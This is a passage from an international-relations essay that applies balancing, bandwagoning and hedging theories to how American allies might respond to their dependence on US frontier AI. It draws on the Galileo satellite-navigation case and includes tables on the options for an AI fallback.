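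The project would also have to buy its chips from an American company. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the lithography machines and materials Nvidia depends on, so that Nvidia lobbies Washington to let the sales continue. This might work, but it would use up the coalition's best leverage just to get the project started.

The dispute over such projects is about whether a cheaper version has any value. Leicht argues that a "fast follower", a company that stays some months behind the leaders, fails in the case that matters, when Washington restricts access to frontier AI. Followers can then no longer study or copy it, and second place is little protection against those who have it. If Washington doesn't restrict access, he argues, allies would do better to buy American models and spend the money on using them well. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply on the blog guywj, calls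 this the best writing on the subject but raises the concern that it amounts to a case for doing nothing, since Leicht expects no government to pay the full cost.

Leicht's argument is strongest for military and cyber uses, where a lead of a few months can decide who wins. It is weaker for ordinary administration, where an older model that nobody can switch off would keep an office running if access to newer ones were cut off. Such a fallback is worth having, but it would not enable an ally to resist American power, and Leicht is right to separate it from a project that might.

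Governments that agree about a danger may still each wait for others to counter it. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this buck-passing and explain when to expect it. Before 1914, European leaders believed that attackers had the advantage and that a vulnerable ally could fall quickly, so they tied themselves tightly together. In the 1930s they believed that defenders had the advantage, and Britain and France each left as much of the burden of stopping Hitler as possible to others. In both periods the leaders were wrong about which side had the advantage, but their beliefs still shaped their alliances. By analogy, governments that expect open models to stay close behind the frontier will feel able to wait. A joint project becomes more likely if they come to believe that falling behind, even briefly, would be irreversible, but by then it may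 be too late to start one.

### When an ally fears a third state more

Many American allies face a greater danger than the AI leader, which the argument so far has treated as the main threat. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) argues that weaker states will tolerate coercion from a dominant power if they depend heavily on its market or face greater threats from other states. Balance-of-threat theory therefore implies opposite strategies for two allies that depend equally on American AI. An ally that fears the United States most should build alternatives and look for partners, while one that fears China or Russia more should move closer to the United States, accept worse terms, and share more of its own technology, because American strength protects it.

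In Walt's terms, the second ally is balancing against China or Russia, even though it looks like a follower of the United States. Motin likewise includes an existing conflict with a third rival among his three conditions for siding with a potential hegemon. The other two are the hegemon's offensive capabilities and the support available from other great powers. Leicht similarly doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join his coalition, because they have bilateral ties to Washington and need security guarantees.

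The fork also explains why Walt can argue in one 2026 article that former friends are distancing themselves from the United States, and in another that it is "not about to face a vast countervailing coalition". Many of these states still have an enemy closer to home. But the fork also lets scholars make the theory fit either outcome, because they can say that an ally feared Washington most if it resists and feared someone else if it complies. To avoid this, they have to establish how the ally ranked its threats using evidence that predates the AI decision, such as defence reviews, intelligence assessments and troop positions.

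With that safeguard, balance-of-threat theory makes at least four predictions about America's allies that evidence could refute:

1. Among allies that depend about equally on American AI, those that already ranked China or Russia as the greater danger will align more closely with the United States. The theory is in trouble if the allies most afraid of those two states are the first to build systems meant to replace American ones.
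2. Efforts to resist American power will increase after threatening American conduct, such as territorial claims or the use of AI access to extract concessions. If they instead rise steadily with America's technical lead, whatever Washington does, Waltz's simpler theory is the better one.
3. Allies with large economies and willing partners will resist a threatening leader more than small or isolated ones will. A rich, well-connected state that feared the United States above all others and still gave in would count against the theory.
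4. Allies will not fund a joint frontier model on anything like Leicht's scale while they regard the United States as careless but not hostile. If several of them come to rank it as their main threat, believe they could still catch up, and make no serious attempt at a joint response within a few years, then Wohlforth's argument about the size of the gap explains their behaviour better than Walt's.

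## Bandwagoning from fear and for profit

### Schweller's case against Walt

Balance-of-threat theory is about governments that feel threatened. A government with no pressing enemy may still want to side with the AI leader, because the leader can offer chips, investment and customers. Schweller thinks this kind of bandwagoning is common and that Walt missed it because of his method.

His first complaint is that Walt tested only threatened states, and he explains it with an image from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. Nearly everyone in a burning house runs for the exits, so watching them reveals little about how people act when there is no fire. A harder test would look for states that were not directly threatened but still made sacrifices to resist an aggressor for their long-term security.

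Walt's definition of bandwagoning as siding with the source of danger narrows the evidence further, because it excludes states that join an unthreatening partner for gain. Schweller thinks this definition describes capitulation, whereas people usually join a bandwagon because they expect it to win. Walt himself had named the hope of spoils as a motive. His examples were Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940 and Stalin's entry into the war against Japan in 1945, and neither man acted mainly to appease the side he joined.

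In Schweller's account, states balance to avoid losing what they have and usually bandwagon to get something they lack, so only balancing requires a threat. He treats aggression as the true opposite of balancing, because balancers respond to it. Balancing is so expensive that most states put it off until they have no choice, while bandwagoning "rarely involves costs".

He concludes that states bandwagon more often than Walt believed, and that compatible political goals explain their choice of partner better than power or threat does. Satisfied states join the side defending the existing order, even when that side is stronger, while dissatisfied states join a rising revisionist, a state that seeks to change that order.

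### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller measures a state's interest as x − y. Here x is how much the state will sacrifice to extend its values, by gaining territory, status or anything else it covets, and y is how much it will sacrifice to defend what it already has. The result is negative for a satisfied state and positive for a revisionist one. The scores below, out of ten, are invented to show how the scale works.

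| Type | x (to extend) | y (to defend) | x − y | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances, or leaves the job to others |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 8 | 6 | +2 | Follows a leader for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | 10 | 1 | +9 | Takes great risks to expand |

Lions are satisfied great powers, usually the ones that built the existing order. Lambs are weak or internally divided states that are unwilling to sacrifice much for any goal. Some of them give in to threats, and others stay out of the way in the hope that the aggressor will attack them last. Schweller counts Czechoslovakia and, more surprisingly, France in the 1930s as lambs.

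Jackals value what they have but want more, so they are opportunists who avoid large risks. Mussolini's Italy is the usual example. Wolves, such as Hitler's Germany, care so little for what they have that they will risk their survival to expand. They never bandwagon because they lead the expansion that other states join.

The subtraction hides the size of each number. A state with x = 3 and y = 1 also scores +2, but it would make no great sacrifice for anything and would probably behave more like a lamb than a jackal. Anyone using the scale therefore needs both numbers, and neither can be observed directly. For AI, x might be the land, electricity, money and regulatory concessions that a government offers for a better place in the industry, and y would be what it gives up to keep control of its data, its rules and the computer systems its ministries run on.

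### Four forms of bandwagoning

In jackal bandwagoning, a weaker revisionist state follows a stronger one for a share of its gains. After the Munich agreement of 1938, German and Italian arbitrators pressed Czechoslovakia into giving Hungary a broad strip of southern Slovakia and Ruthenia, and Hitler let Hungary have the rest of Ruthenia the following March. Hungary joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact and left the League of Nations. Schweller points out that a leader in Hitler's position may need the follower only to stay out of any opposing coalition. The inducements that Leicht expects Washington to offer members of a joint frontier project may be a similar bargain, though for a different cause.

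Piling-on happens once the outcome is clear. Turkey stayed out of the Second World War until 23 February 1945, when it declared war on Germany and Japan. It did so because the Allies had decided to exclude countries that had not joined the war by 1 March from the founding conference of the United Nations. In AI, governments could wait until one country's suppliers had clearly won, then sign whatever declaration admitted them to the meetings where members write the rules. The State Department's draft letter of August 2026 would have applied similar pressure to states tempted by rival groups.

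Some states join a movement because they believe it is the wave of the future. During the Cold War, many poor countries sided with the communist powers without bribes or threats, because they expected to profit from communism as they thought the Soviets and Chinese had. Schweller judges that Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won over more of them than Soviet military pressure could have. A dramatic AI model release might have the same effect today, whether it came from the United States or China.

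Domino bandwagoning starts with an outside event and spreads because neighbouring states are closely linked. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached an accord in 1993, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon reportedly sought similar arrangements. Jordan signed a peace treaty the next year, but the Syrian and Lebanese talks failed. A government whose neighbour secured guaranteed access to frontier models might want the same terms before its own companies lost business.

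A chain reaction can also move away from the leader. According to Lawfare, rival suppliers began to advertise their independence from Washington after the June order on Fable 5. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

### How Walt's side can answer

Fear seems to have played a larger role in several of these cases than Schweller's argument suggests. He says that all forms of bandwagoning share a hope of gain, yet by his own account Turkey wanted to stay neutral until the Allies coerced it. Romania joined the Axis for protection from Russia, Hungary and Bulgaria, and Walt would call that balancing. Tsar Alexander I allied with Napoleon in 1807 after Napoleon offered him Finland and control over European Turkey. But Napoleon had crushed the Russian army at Friedland only weeks before, so the rewards may have done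 little more than make defeat easier to accept.

Schweller's examples also cannot show how common bandwagoning is, because he chose them to illustrate his point and doesn't count the states that could have joined a winner but declined. Walt, by contrast, surveyed whole regions. Schweller also defines bandwagoning more broadly than Walt does, so more cases will qualify under his definition.

Walt's finding that aid has little effect on alignment is a further obstacle, and Schweller reports it without disputing it. A government can accept a reward without changing its alignment.

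The simplest way to reconcile the two theories is to apply Walt's to threatened states and Schweller's to the rest. Both men are realists, and in 1997 the political scientist John Vasquez criticized realists for this kind of fix, arguing that they kept adding variants to rescue a theory the evidence had refuted. In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) replied that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement among realists for a sign of decay. That reply works only if scholars can say in advance which theory applies to which state.

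### What joining costs

The premise that bandwagoning requires almost no sacrifice does not fit Schweller's own evidence. He writes in the same article that members of military alliances always give up some freedom in foreign policy. Venice sided with France in 1499 to gain land in Lombardy. According to Machiavelli, it won a few cities and made the French king ruler of two-thirds of Italy. Nine years later, France joined Spain and Austria to divide Venice's territory. Italy entered the First World War in 1915 to take land from Austria, but the Allies were unimpressed with its contribution and gave it what Schweller calls a loser's share at the peace.

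The premise is more plausible as a claim about expectations, because joiners rarely expect joining to do them much harm. The harms of relying on foreign AI are also easy to overlook, because they are small while relations are good. In the February 2026 essay *Import Imperatives*, Leicht sorts them into three levels. A supplier can gouge its customers by raising prices or providing weaker versions of its models. It can restrict supply when computing power is short, to keep more for training or for domestic buyers. Or it can cut customers off altogether.

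Leicht called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility for years. The June order, four months later, was milder than the cut-off he had in mind, but it showed that officials would risk that credibility with little thought. Buying from several American companies gives an ally some protection against gouging, but none against an order that binds all of them.

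Venice's mistake has a counterpart in AI. The fees allies pay American developers help finance the next models and data centres, so each customer slightly extends the American lead it depends on.

### From territory to chips

Most of the states in Schweller's history wanted land, which a state keeps until someone takes it back. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria in return for its support. Bavaria changed sides in October 1813, days before his defeat at Leipzig, and kept most of its gains or received other land in exchange. But as Leicht notes, nobody can stockpile access to a frontier model. A government that broke with Washington could lose the newest models the same day, though it would keep its buildings, its chips and its engineers' skills.

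A leader that supplies rewards continuously can threaten to cut them off, which gives it leverage over its followers that Napoleon never had. On this reasoning, states that join for AI should be slower to defect than states that joined for territory. They should also press for rewards they could keep, such as data centres and training, and value subscriptions less.

Conquest also requires a loser, while trade can benefit both sides, but this difference shrinks when chips are scarce. Nvidia cannot supply everyone who wants its best processors, so a large allocation to one country means a longer wait for another. Governments therefore compete for places in the queue, much as allies once competed over a peace settlement.

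Schweller's definition of a revisionist is the part of the theory that applies least well to AI, because he reserves the word for states willing to use military force to get what they want. No American ally is preparing to fight for processors, so "jackal" can describe an AI importer only by analogy, as a state that would sacrifice more to rise than to protect what it has. Buying chips is evidence of alignment only when the buyer also gives political support.

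The United States does offer rewards beyond an ordinary sale. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios gave details of the American export programme at India's AI summit in 2026. The programme would bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the American stack and finance purchases through the World Bank and two American government lenders. A new branch of the Peace Corps would help governments use AI in public services.

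### Whether the leader is a revisionist

The United States' treatment of allies since January 2025 makes it hard to classify the country as a lion on Schweller's scale, even though it built much of the existing international order.

Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, trace the difficulty to the scale itself, which measures how dissatisfied a state is but not what it is dissatisfied with. Their main example is the George W. Bush administration, which wanted both to change some international rules and to preserve American dominance, so no single point on the scale can describe its position.

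They replace the line with two questions. Does the state accept the present distribution of military power, and does it accept the rest of the order, such as its rules, institutions and borders?

| | Accepts the order | Wants to change the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the distribution of power** | Status-quo | Reformist |
| **Wants to change the distribution of power** | Positionalist | Revolutionary |

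The United States of 2026 fits best in the reformist category, although "reformist" understates its demand for Greenland. It wants to keep its lead and rewrite the terms on which other states deal with it. Scholars have not agreed on a name for this approach. Walt calls the country a "predatory hegemon". He notes that Barry Posen called Trump's strategy "illiberal hegemony" in 2018 and that Oren Cass more recently described its essence as a demand for "reciprocity".

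The question is harder to answer for AI, because there was hardly a settled order to revise. Washington dropped the diffusion rule before companies had to comply, and no treaty governs who may use a frontier model. A state that writes the first rules in a field may be overbearing without being revisionist. The charge of revisionism is better founded where Washington uses AI to change older arrangements, for example by treating treaty allies no better than anyone else.

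In Schweller's theory, states may also bandwagon with a leader that defends the status quo. He says that jackals also trail lions on the verge of victory, and that satisfied states willingly join a status-quo coalition. The leader's aims affect who follows it. A United States that defended the old order would attract the countries that had done well under it. A reformist United States should appeal more to governments that the old rules held back, including those in the diffusion rule's middle tier, and should unsettle the allies that had prospered most.

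### The case for importing American AI

The best-developed argument for joining comes from Leicht, who thinks middle powers should buy their frontier AI from abroad, preferably from the United States. He begins with competition. Companies with weaker AI will lose business to rivals with better systems. Governments will face a flood of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings, and will need comparable AI to process them. A country's cyber defences will have to keep pace with its attackers' tools. In each case, a system's usefulness depends on how it compares with the ones the other side uses, so a model that was adequate last year may no longer be.

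He then argues that middle powers cannot supply this need themselves. Most of the projects they have announced would at best match the computing power America had a year earlier, and the American total keeps growing. He worries more about national champions that stay some months behind than about outright failures, because the former fail slowly. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million on one will be tempted to wait another year, and then to protect it by making companies and civil servants use it. He jokes that French officials already begin every meeting by spending five minutes trying to log in to a state-approved substitute for Zoom before giving up and telephoning.

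*The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), by Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, puts the argument more hopefully. Middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI, but they could lead in using it in their governments and economies.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht compares the alternative to a country that kept improving its sailing ships during the Industrial Revolution. Life there might keep getting better, but the country would have less and less to offer the states that had moved ahead. He admits that South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later competed in world markets. They could do so because they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with, and today's middle powers mostly are not. This is wave-of-the-future reasoning, so its force depends on whether the expected AI transformation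 happens.

Leicht recommends that countries rely on agreements between governments and developers that set the terms for a whole economy, rather than on ordinary subscriptions. He names the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal, which has since stalled, as perhaps the nearest example. He says a country should build its applications so that it can switch models if a developer overcharges, and draw on data centres in several places in case of shortages. It should also keep its own secure computers for national security work and help maintain a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared reserve in case its access is cut off. Countries with spare land, power or money could also host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the models.

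### Objections to importing

The argument depends on small differences between models mattering a great deal, and Leicht is unsure how widely they do. In the interview with Reed (2026), he granted that finding a new material a few months before a competitor might matter little if the product then takes 24 months to leave the factory. He expects short leads to matter more as factories and laboratories become automated. Until then, the argument is strong for cyber defence and financial trading but weaker for most manufacturing.

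A second difficulty is that the seller's aims conflict with the buyer's safeguards. Leicht also helped write the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which advises Washington to become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. The better that strategy works, the fewer alternatives an importer will have when it needs one. Leicht considers the two sides' interests largely compatible because allies buy more readily from a supplier they trust, which is true if the exporter is patient.

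Hosting data centres may also give less protection than he supposes. He argues that the United States would be reluctant to break such a deal because it would lose the computing power. But a data centre abroad can keep serving American customers over the network after its owner has cut off local ones. The host would then have to threaten to cut off the electricity, and few governments would lightly make that threat against the ally that protects them.

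The hardest problem is guaranteeing access to imported AI, and *The Race Worth Winning* lists what arrangements could "durably guarantee" it as an open question. By May 2026 Leicht was warning in *Cut Off* that access would soon be scarce and selective, and after the June order he wrote that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI" (Leicht's essay on the joint model). He still thinks managed dependence is the best realistic course, because he expects no coalition to pay for the alternative. This defends importing only as the least bad option, a much weaker claim than he made for it in February.

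Critics mostly accept that allies will import AI and argue about the terms. Brookings treats the June order as proof that the risk from superpowers "is not abstract", and wants middle powers to preserve a choice between the United States and China. The research group Forethought advises them to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. Above all, it wants them to use that leverage to demand that any superintelligent system America builds refuse to help disempower them. Leicht, who is more resigned, says in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that joining requires "geopolitical submission", which seems at odds with Schweller's idea of a nearly free ride.

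### Who joins, what they ask for and when they leave

If Schweller is right, the first governments to join will be those with a lot to gain from American AI and little of their own to protect. They will have land, energy or capital to offer, no large domestic software industry, and some grievance about their rank under the old rules. They will join without pressure, whether or not they face a dangerous neighbour. If the early joiners are instead mainly seriously threatened states that rely on American protection, Walt's theory already explains their choice.

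Their requests should differ too. A government seeking profit will bargain over chip licences, data centres at home, stakes in American companies, and access to new models on the same day as American customers. A government that fears attack will care more about troops, weapons and promises of defence, and will accept poor terms on AI to get them. Many allies will ask for both, and their motive will become clear only when they have to choose between them.

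Allies that follow for profit can be expected to leave when the rewards stop, when another supplier offers more, or when the leader no longer looks likely to win. Frightened allies should stay in those cases, but leave when the danger recedes or another protector appears. In Schweller's history, the leader often causes the break. Napoleon and Hitler both attacked willing followers, and so created coalitions that their enemies had been unable to assemble. An AI leader that cut off its own customers would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

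Because new models are released continually, governments would probably begin leaving the American side quietly, by giving new contracts to other suppliers and having ministries test open-weight models, long before any of them announced a change of policy. The June order offers an early test. Governments that had joined for gain should have started looking for other suppliers or demanding firmer guarantees by the end of 2026, even though America's military commitments had not changed. If they signed further deals on the old terms, they either considered the order an accident or had no better alternative.

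## Hedging as insurance against an uncertain leader

### From wheat futures to Southeast Asia

A government can also sign another deal with the AI leader while paying for a way to manage without it. Spending on both would be wasteful if the government knew how the leader would behave, but when it doesn't know, the extra spending is insurance.

Scholars took the word "hedging" from finance. Suppose a farmer will sell her wheat in September, when a bushel might fetch $5 or $7. In spring she signs a futures contract that fixes the price at $6. If the market price falls to $5, the contract makes up the missing dollar, and if it rises to $7, the contract costs her the extra dollar. The contract protects her only because it pays out when her crop loses value. Kuik and Rozman, in *Light or Heavy Hedging*, find similar behaviour in trade, language and politics, wherever the stakes and the uncertainty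 are both high.

Foreign policy scholars took up the idea after the Cold War. During that conflict, many small states had faced fairly clear threats from one superpower or the other. *Hedging as Risk Management* (Haacke and Ciorciari, 2022) recounts that by the 1990s governments were less sure what to fear, because they did not know how the United States would use its unrivalled strength or what kind of power China would become. Southeast Asia was the first big case because its governments wanted both trade with China and an American military presence.

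### Five definitions

In *Meeting the China challenge*, Goh studied Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. She defines hedging as taking "a middle position that forestalls or avoids having to choose one side" at the other's obvious expense, which states do when they cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality. The three states encouraged the United States to offset Chinese influence, dealt with China on every level in the hope of moderating its conduct, and gave several large powers a stake in regional stability. Goh thinks they were guarding against Chinese domination, an American withdrawal and regional disorder.

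Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian scholar whose work has shaped the field, says a state is hedging only if it pursues two sets of policies that counteract each other, not merely if it takes a middle position. The first set maximises returns while relations with a big power are good, through trade, joint institutions and deference on selected issues. The second limits the damage if relations turn bad, by diversifying trade, using diplomacy to stop any one power dominating, and strengthening the state's forces without naming an enemy. Kuik calls states that put more effort into the second set heavy hedgers, and the rest light hedgers.

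Kuik, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, defines hedging by three attributes. Active neutrality means repeatedly signalling that the state takes no side. Inclusive diversification means building economic and strategic ties widely enough that no partner can coerce the state. Adaptive offsets are deliberately contradictory measures, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another, that preserve a fallback. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, adds that international conditions largely determine when a state starts or stops hedging, while domestic politics determines how it hedges. A summary of the book from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) lists the same three attributes.

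Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging*, define hedging much more narrowly. They exclude activities that force no trade-off on a state's security choices, and count only signalling that creates "ambiguity over the extent of a secondary state's shared security interests" with the great powers. A state that hedges in this sense gains autonomy, but it can't count on either side's help. Many Asian states with American treaties or territorial disputes with China are balancing under this definition, however much they trade with China.

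Brock Tessman's "strategic hedging" is a strategy for second-tier powers facing a single leader. *Measuring Strategic Hedging Capability of Second-Tier States Under Unipolarity* (Geeraerts and Salman, 2016) describes it as becoming more competitive, militarily and economically, while avoiding a direct confrontation with that leader. It can also insure a state against losing public goods or subsidies that the leader provides. Tessman and Wolfe's main example is China's energy policy.

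Haacke and Ciorciari argue that states balance against threats and hedge against risks. A threat comes from a state that seems to have the intent and the means to do harm now. A risk is a harm that may never happen, and its seriousness depends on its likelihood and impact, which governments have to judge for themselves. They confine hedging to risks that other states pose to a country's core political and security objectives, including the risks of an alliance itself. They leave out the pursuit of gain, which Kuik considers half of the strategy.

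### One AI reserve under all five

A hypothetical NATO member in 2027 runs most of its civil service on American AI under a five-year contract. It has signed the Pax Silica declaration, and its ministers repeatedly say that they stand with Washington. It also spends €200 million a year on government servers that could run an open-weight model for hospitals and the power grid if the country lost access to American AI.

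| Definition | Is it hedging? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goh | Probably not | The government has chosen a side |
| Kuik | No | It has a fallback, but it isn't neutral |
| Lim and Cooper | No | The reserve costs money but creates no doubt about the country's loyalties |
| Tessman and Wolfe | Probably | The country can cope better without the leader and has avoided a confrontation |
| Haacke and Ciorciari | Yes | The government is managing a risk to essential services that its alliance partner poses |

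The verdict on Goh is tentative because one of her cases, Thailand, is an American treaty ally, so a treaty alone can't rule out hedging in her account.

The disagreement is mostly about what to observe. Goh, Kuik, and Lim and Cooper look at where a state stands between rival powers, while the other two definitions concern how it handles its dependence on one of them. Small changes to the example would change the answers. If ministers became evasive about whether they would support Washington in a crisis over Taiwan, the country would show the ambiguity that Lim and Cooper require. If its intelligence service concluded that Washington intended to use AI access to extract territory, Haacke and Ciorciari would stop calling the reserve a hedge, because the risk would have become a threat.

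The risk-based definition is the most useful for treaty allies, since most of them chose a side long ago and still worry about the terms of the alliance. It needs to include Lim and Cooper's requirement that a hedge involve a sacrifice.

### Whether hedging explains anything

That addition matters because critics say the concept covers almost anything a careful government does. Scholars have at some point described nearly every state in the Asia-Pacific as a hedger, and several of the same states as balancers. In the collection that Kuik and Rozman introduce, for example, Malcolm Cook finds Australia bandwagoning with the United States while hedging more heavily against China. Kuik's later study classifies Australia as balancing. Australian policy hardened between the two studies, but the labels would be hard to tell apart even if both were applied to the same year.

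Haacke and Ciorciari report two other versions of the complaint. David Martin Jones and Nicole Jenne regard hedging as little more than prudent diplomacy, in which states adjust to events without a plan. John Hemmings suggests that an apparent hedge may only show that a government's departments disagree. This could easily happen in AI. If an economy ministry signed with an American cloud provider while a digital ministry funded a national model, and neither consulted the other, the result would look from abroad like a sophisticated hedge.

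If the critics are right, no evidence could count against the theory, because any choice an ally made would fit it. Buying American AI would count as maximising returns, buying French AI as limiting risk, and buying both as a perfect example of hedging.

Kuik counts a state as hedging only if it pursues both of his sets of policies at once. This excludes few cases, since almost every country trades with a great power and maintains an army. Tessman and Wolfe use a four-step procedure to identify possible hedges and then discard those that are really hard balancing, normal diplomatic friction or a simple pursuit of power. Their test is stricter, but telling a hedge from a pursuit of power still requires working out why a government acted. Geeraerts and Salman built an index from six indicators, including national output, government debt and military spending, and applied it to seven countries,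 of which China scored highest. But the index measures how well a state could hedge, and a strong state may choose not to.

The best reply is to require that a hedging ally give something up, because sacrifices are visible and governments avoid making them without a reason. An ally can spend money maintaining servers it hopes not to need, use a weaker model than it could buy, or give up some American goodwill. Lim and Cooper set a stricter test, requiring the sacrifice to be in security choices. Even the looser test excludes speeches about digital sovereignty and most memorandums of understanding. It also excludes an agency that uses a Chinese open-weight model to save money, because any protection it gets is a by-product.

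Suppose losing American AI for a month would cost the imaginary NATO member €2 billion, its government puts the chance at 5 percent a year, and the reserve would prevent 60 percent of the damage. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.6 × €2 billion, or €60 million a year, well below the €200 million price. The reserve would break even at a chance of about 17 percent. The government might still buy it at 5 percent, for the same reason that people pay more for home insurance than they expect to lose on average. Hedging makes most sense when a cut-off is neither very unlikely nor nearly certain. If ministers thought a permanent one was nearly certain, they should replace the supplier instead.

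Budgets are also better evidence of hedging than official statements. Kuik observes that governments almost never describe their own policy as hedging, partly because the word sounds two-faced and partly because announcing a hedge reveals their distrust of the other side.

### Hedging against one's own ally

Kuik and Rozman limit their framework to regions where two or more great powers compete for influence. A state in such a region fears backing the wrong power. If one power fails it, the state may be able to turn to another, and staying ambiguous about its alignment gives the powers a reason to keep courting it.

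An ally worried about its own protector has a different problem. The protector may abandon it in a crisis, or stay and exploit its dependence. Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026), in *The Hedgers*, quote the political scientist David Lake's description of hedging as "an insurance policy against opportunism", which fits the second danger. Turning to the rival power could forfeit the protection the ally wants to keep, so its fallback has to be its own capacity or third countries. Ambiguity about its loyalty would also harm the ally by giving the protector an excuse to leave.

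The precautions against abandonment and exploitation conflict. An ally that fears abandonment usually moves closer to its protector by hosting troops, buying weapons or adopting its technology. Each of these steps makes the ally easier to exploit. An ally that fears exploitation looks for other suppliers, which the protector may see as disloyal. A government with both fears will probably publicize its military commitments and say little about its AI reserve, or present the reserve as protection against hackers and power cuts.

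Laïdi and Tiberghien doubt that treaty allies have much room to hedge. They think Washington can compel countries such as Japan, Canada and Britain to comply, leaving them with at most "a minor hedging component". He and Feng (2023), in *After Hedging*, likewise expect the space for hedging to shrink as US-China rivalry intensifies. By contrast, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Strategic Choices for Middle Powers Navigating U.S.-China Competition* describes traditional allies trying to distance themselves somewhat from Trump after his tariffs and his threats to annex Greenland.

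Part of this dispute is over what "hedging" means. Laïdi and Tiberghien define strategic hedging as engaging with all the major powers without a formal alliance with any, which excludes treaty allies. But an ally can store an AI model for emergencies without courting Beijing.

### Galileo beside GPS

European governments have built a costly backup to an American system before. By the 1990s much of the world relied on the Global Positioning System, a satellite network run by the US Air Force and free for anyone to use. Until May 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. The European Union and the European Space Agency decided to build their own system, Galileo. Agence Europe (2001) reported that in December 2001 President Jacques Chirac of France called for more spending on space and warned that Europe could be reduced to a "vassal".

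Americans found Galileo baffling. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, saw no chance that Washington would switch off GPS for Europe, and reported that Americans therefore suspected a commercial motive or a wish to constrain US forces. Even if Lewis was right about the risk, Europeans could not verify this. A leader knows its own intentions better than its allies do, so it will often consider their insurance unnecessary and a little insulting.

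American officials first argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo redundant. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to his counterparts in the 15 EU countries. He objected that Galileo's planned signals shared frequencies with a new military GPS signal, which would make it harder to deny navigation to an enemy in wartime. By 2003 Washington had accepted that it could not stop the project. It proposed making Galileo a subordinate part of GPS and finally settled for two independent but compatible systems. Under the 2004 agreement, Europe protected the American military signal, and the United States adopted the European design for its own future civilian signal.

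Beidleman (2006), a US Air Force officer, calls Europe's Galileo satellite navigation project balancing in *GPS versus Galileo*. The paper lists Europe's motives as better performance, a share of a growing market, and independence, including protection in case Washington degraded or denied GPS during a crisis. But Europe stayed in NATO, kept using GPS and negotiated to make the two systems work together, which makes Galileo look more like a hedge.

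Galileo's commercial motive complicates this reading. Lewis cites a forecast that the system would yield about $13 billion by 2020, and a project that pays for itself is an investment rather than insurance. But the private financing collapsed in 2007, and European governments paid for the system themselves. Their willingness to continue without the promised profits is the best evidence that they valued the independence it gave them.

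Europe's credible plan for a backup to GPS improved the terms it got from the leader, the United States, long before Galileo began limited services in December 2016. According to Lewis, the White House stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal six years ahead of its own deadline partly because of the threat of Galileo. GPS has also served as a backup for Galileo, keeping receivers working when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019.

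An AI reserve would be harder to build than Galileo because it would need American chips. It would also be harder to keep useful, because models go out of date in a way that a navigation signal accurate to a few metres does not.

### What an AI hedge consists of

The farmer's contract protects her because it pays out when wheat prices fall. An ally can judge an AI hedge the same way, by asking whether the event that cut off the main supply would also disable the backup.

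| Measure | Insures against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Price rises, outages, or an order against one company | Orders covering every supplier from the same country |
| Open-weight models in reserve | Losing access to closed models | Work that needs the newest models; shortage of chips |
| Portable workloads | Slow, expensive switching | Cases where there is nothing to switch to |
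| Domestic capacity in critical uses | Foreign control of cloud services | Everything outside those uses; supply of new chips |

In June 2026, a second American supplier would have been enough, because a ministry that also had a contract with OpenAI could have moved its work there. To protect itself against an order that binds every American developer, a ministry needs a supplier under another government, which probably means accepting a weaker model or a Chinese one.

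Storing an open-weight model is cheap, because a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is expensive, because the chips must hold all the parameters in fast memory. One copy needs roughly a server with eight top-end processors, and a civil service with thousands of simultaneous users needs many copies. A government can reduce the cost by lending the machines to universities until it needs them. It also has to replace the stored model as better ones appear, and test each for unreliable or slanted answers. A Chinese model running on a ministry's own servers can work without any connection to China, but Washington may still object to it.

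Workloads are portable if an organisation can move them to another model or cloud without rebuilding them. This requires keeping data in common formats, sending all requests through one piece of software where staff can change the model, and maintaining a set of test tasks to check that the replacement is good enough. Instructions written for one model often work less well with another, so an organisation can only be confident in the switch if it has rehearsed it. A ministry could run on its reserve for one day each year to see what fails. Portability is probably the cheapest of the four measures, and the other three are of little use without it.

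Domestic capacity means computers, staff and operators under the country's own jurisdiction. A data centre on home soil doesn't qualify if an American company runs it. Few countries could afford to supply their whole economy this way, so governments have to decide which services cannot stop. Power, hospitals and defence are obvious candidates. The choice resembles the "modest self-protection in case potential threats materialize" that Ciorciari (2019) describes in *The variable effectiveness of hedging strategies*.

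The second supplier, the reserve and the domestic data centre will usually still run on Nvidia's processors, so one American decision on chip exports could gradually weaken all of them. A stockpile of chips would only delay the effect. The main alternatives, from AMD and Google, are also American. Huawei offers a non-American alternative, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using its chips could breach American export rules. An AI hedge can therefore protect an ally much better against a sudden loss of models or cloud services than against a gradual loss of access to hardware.

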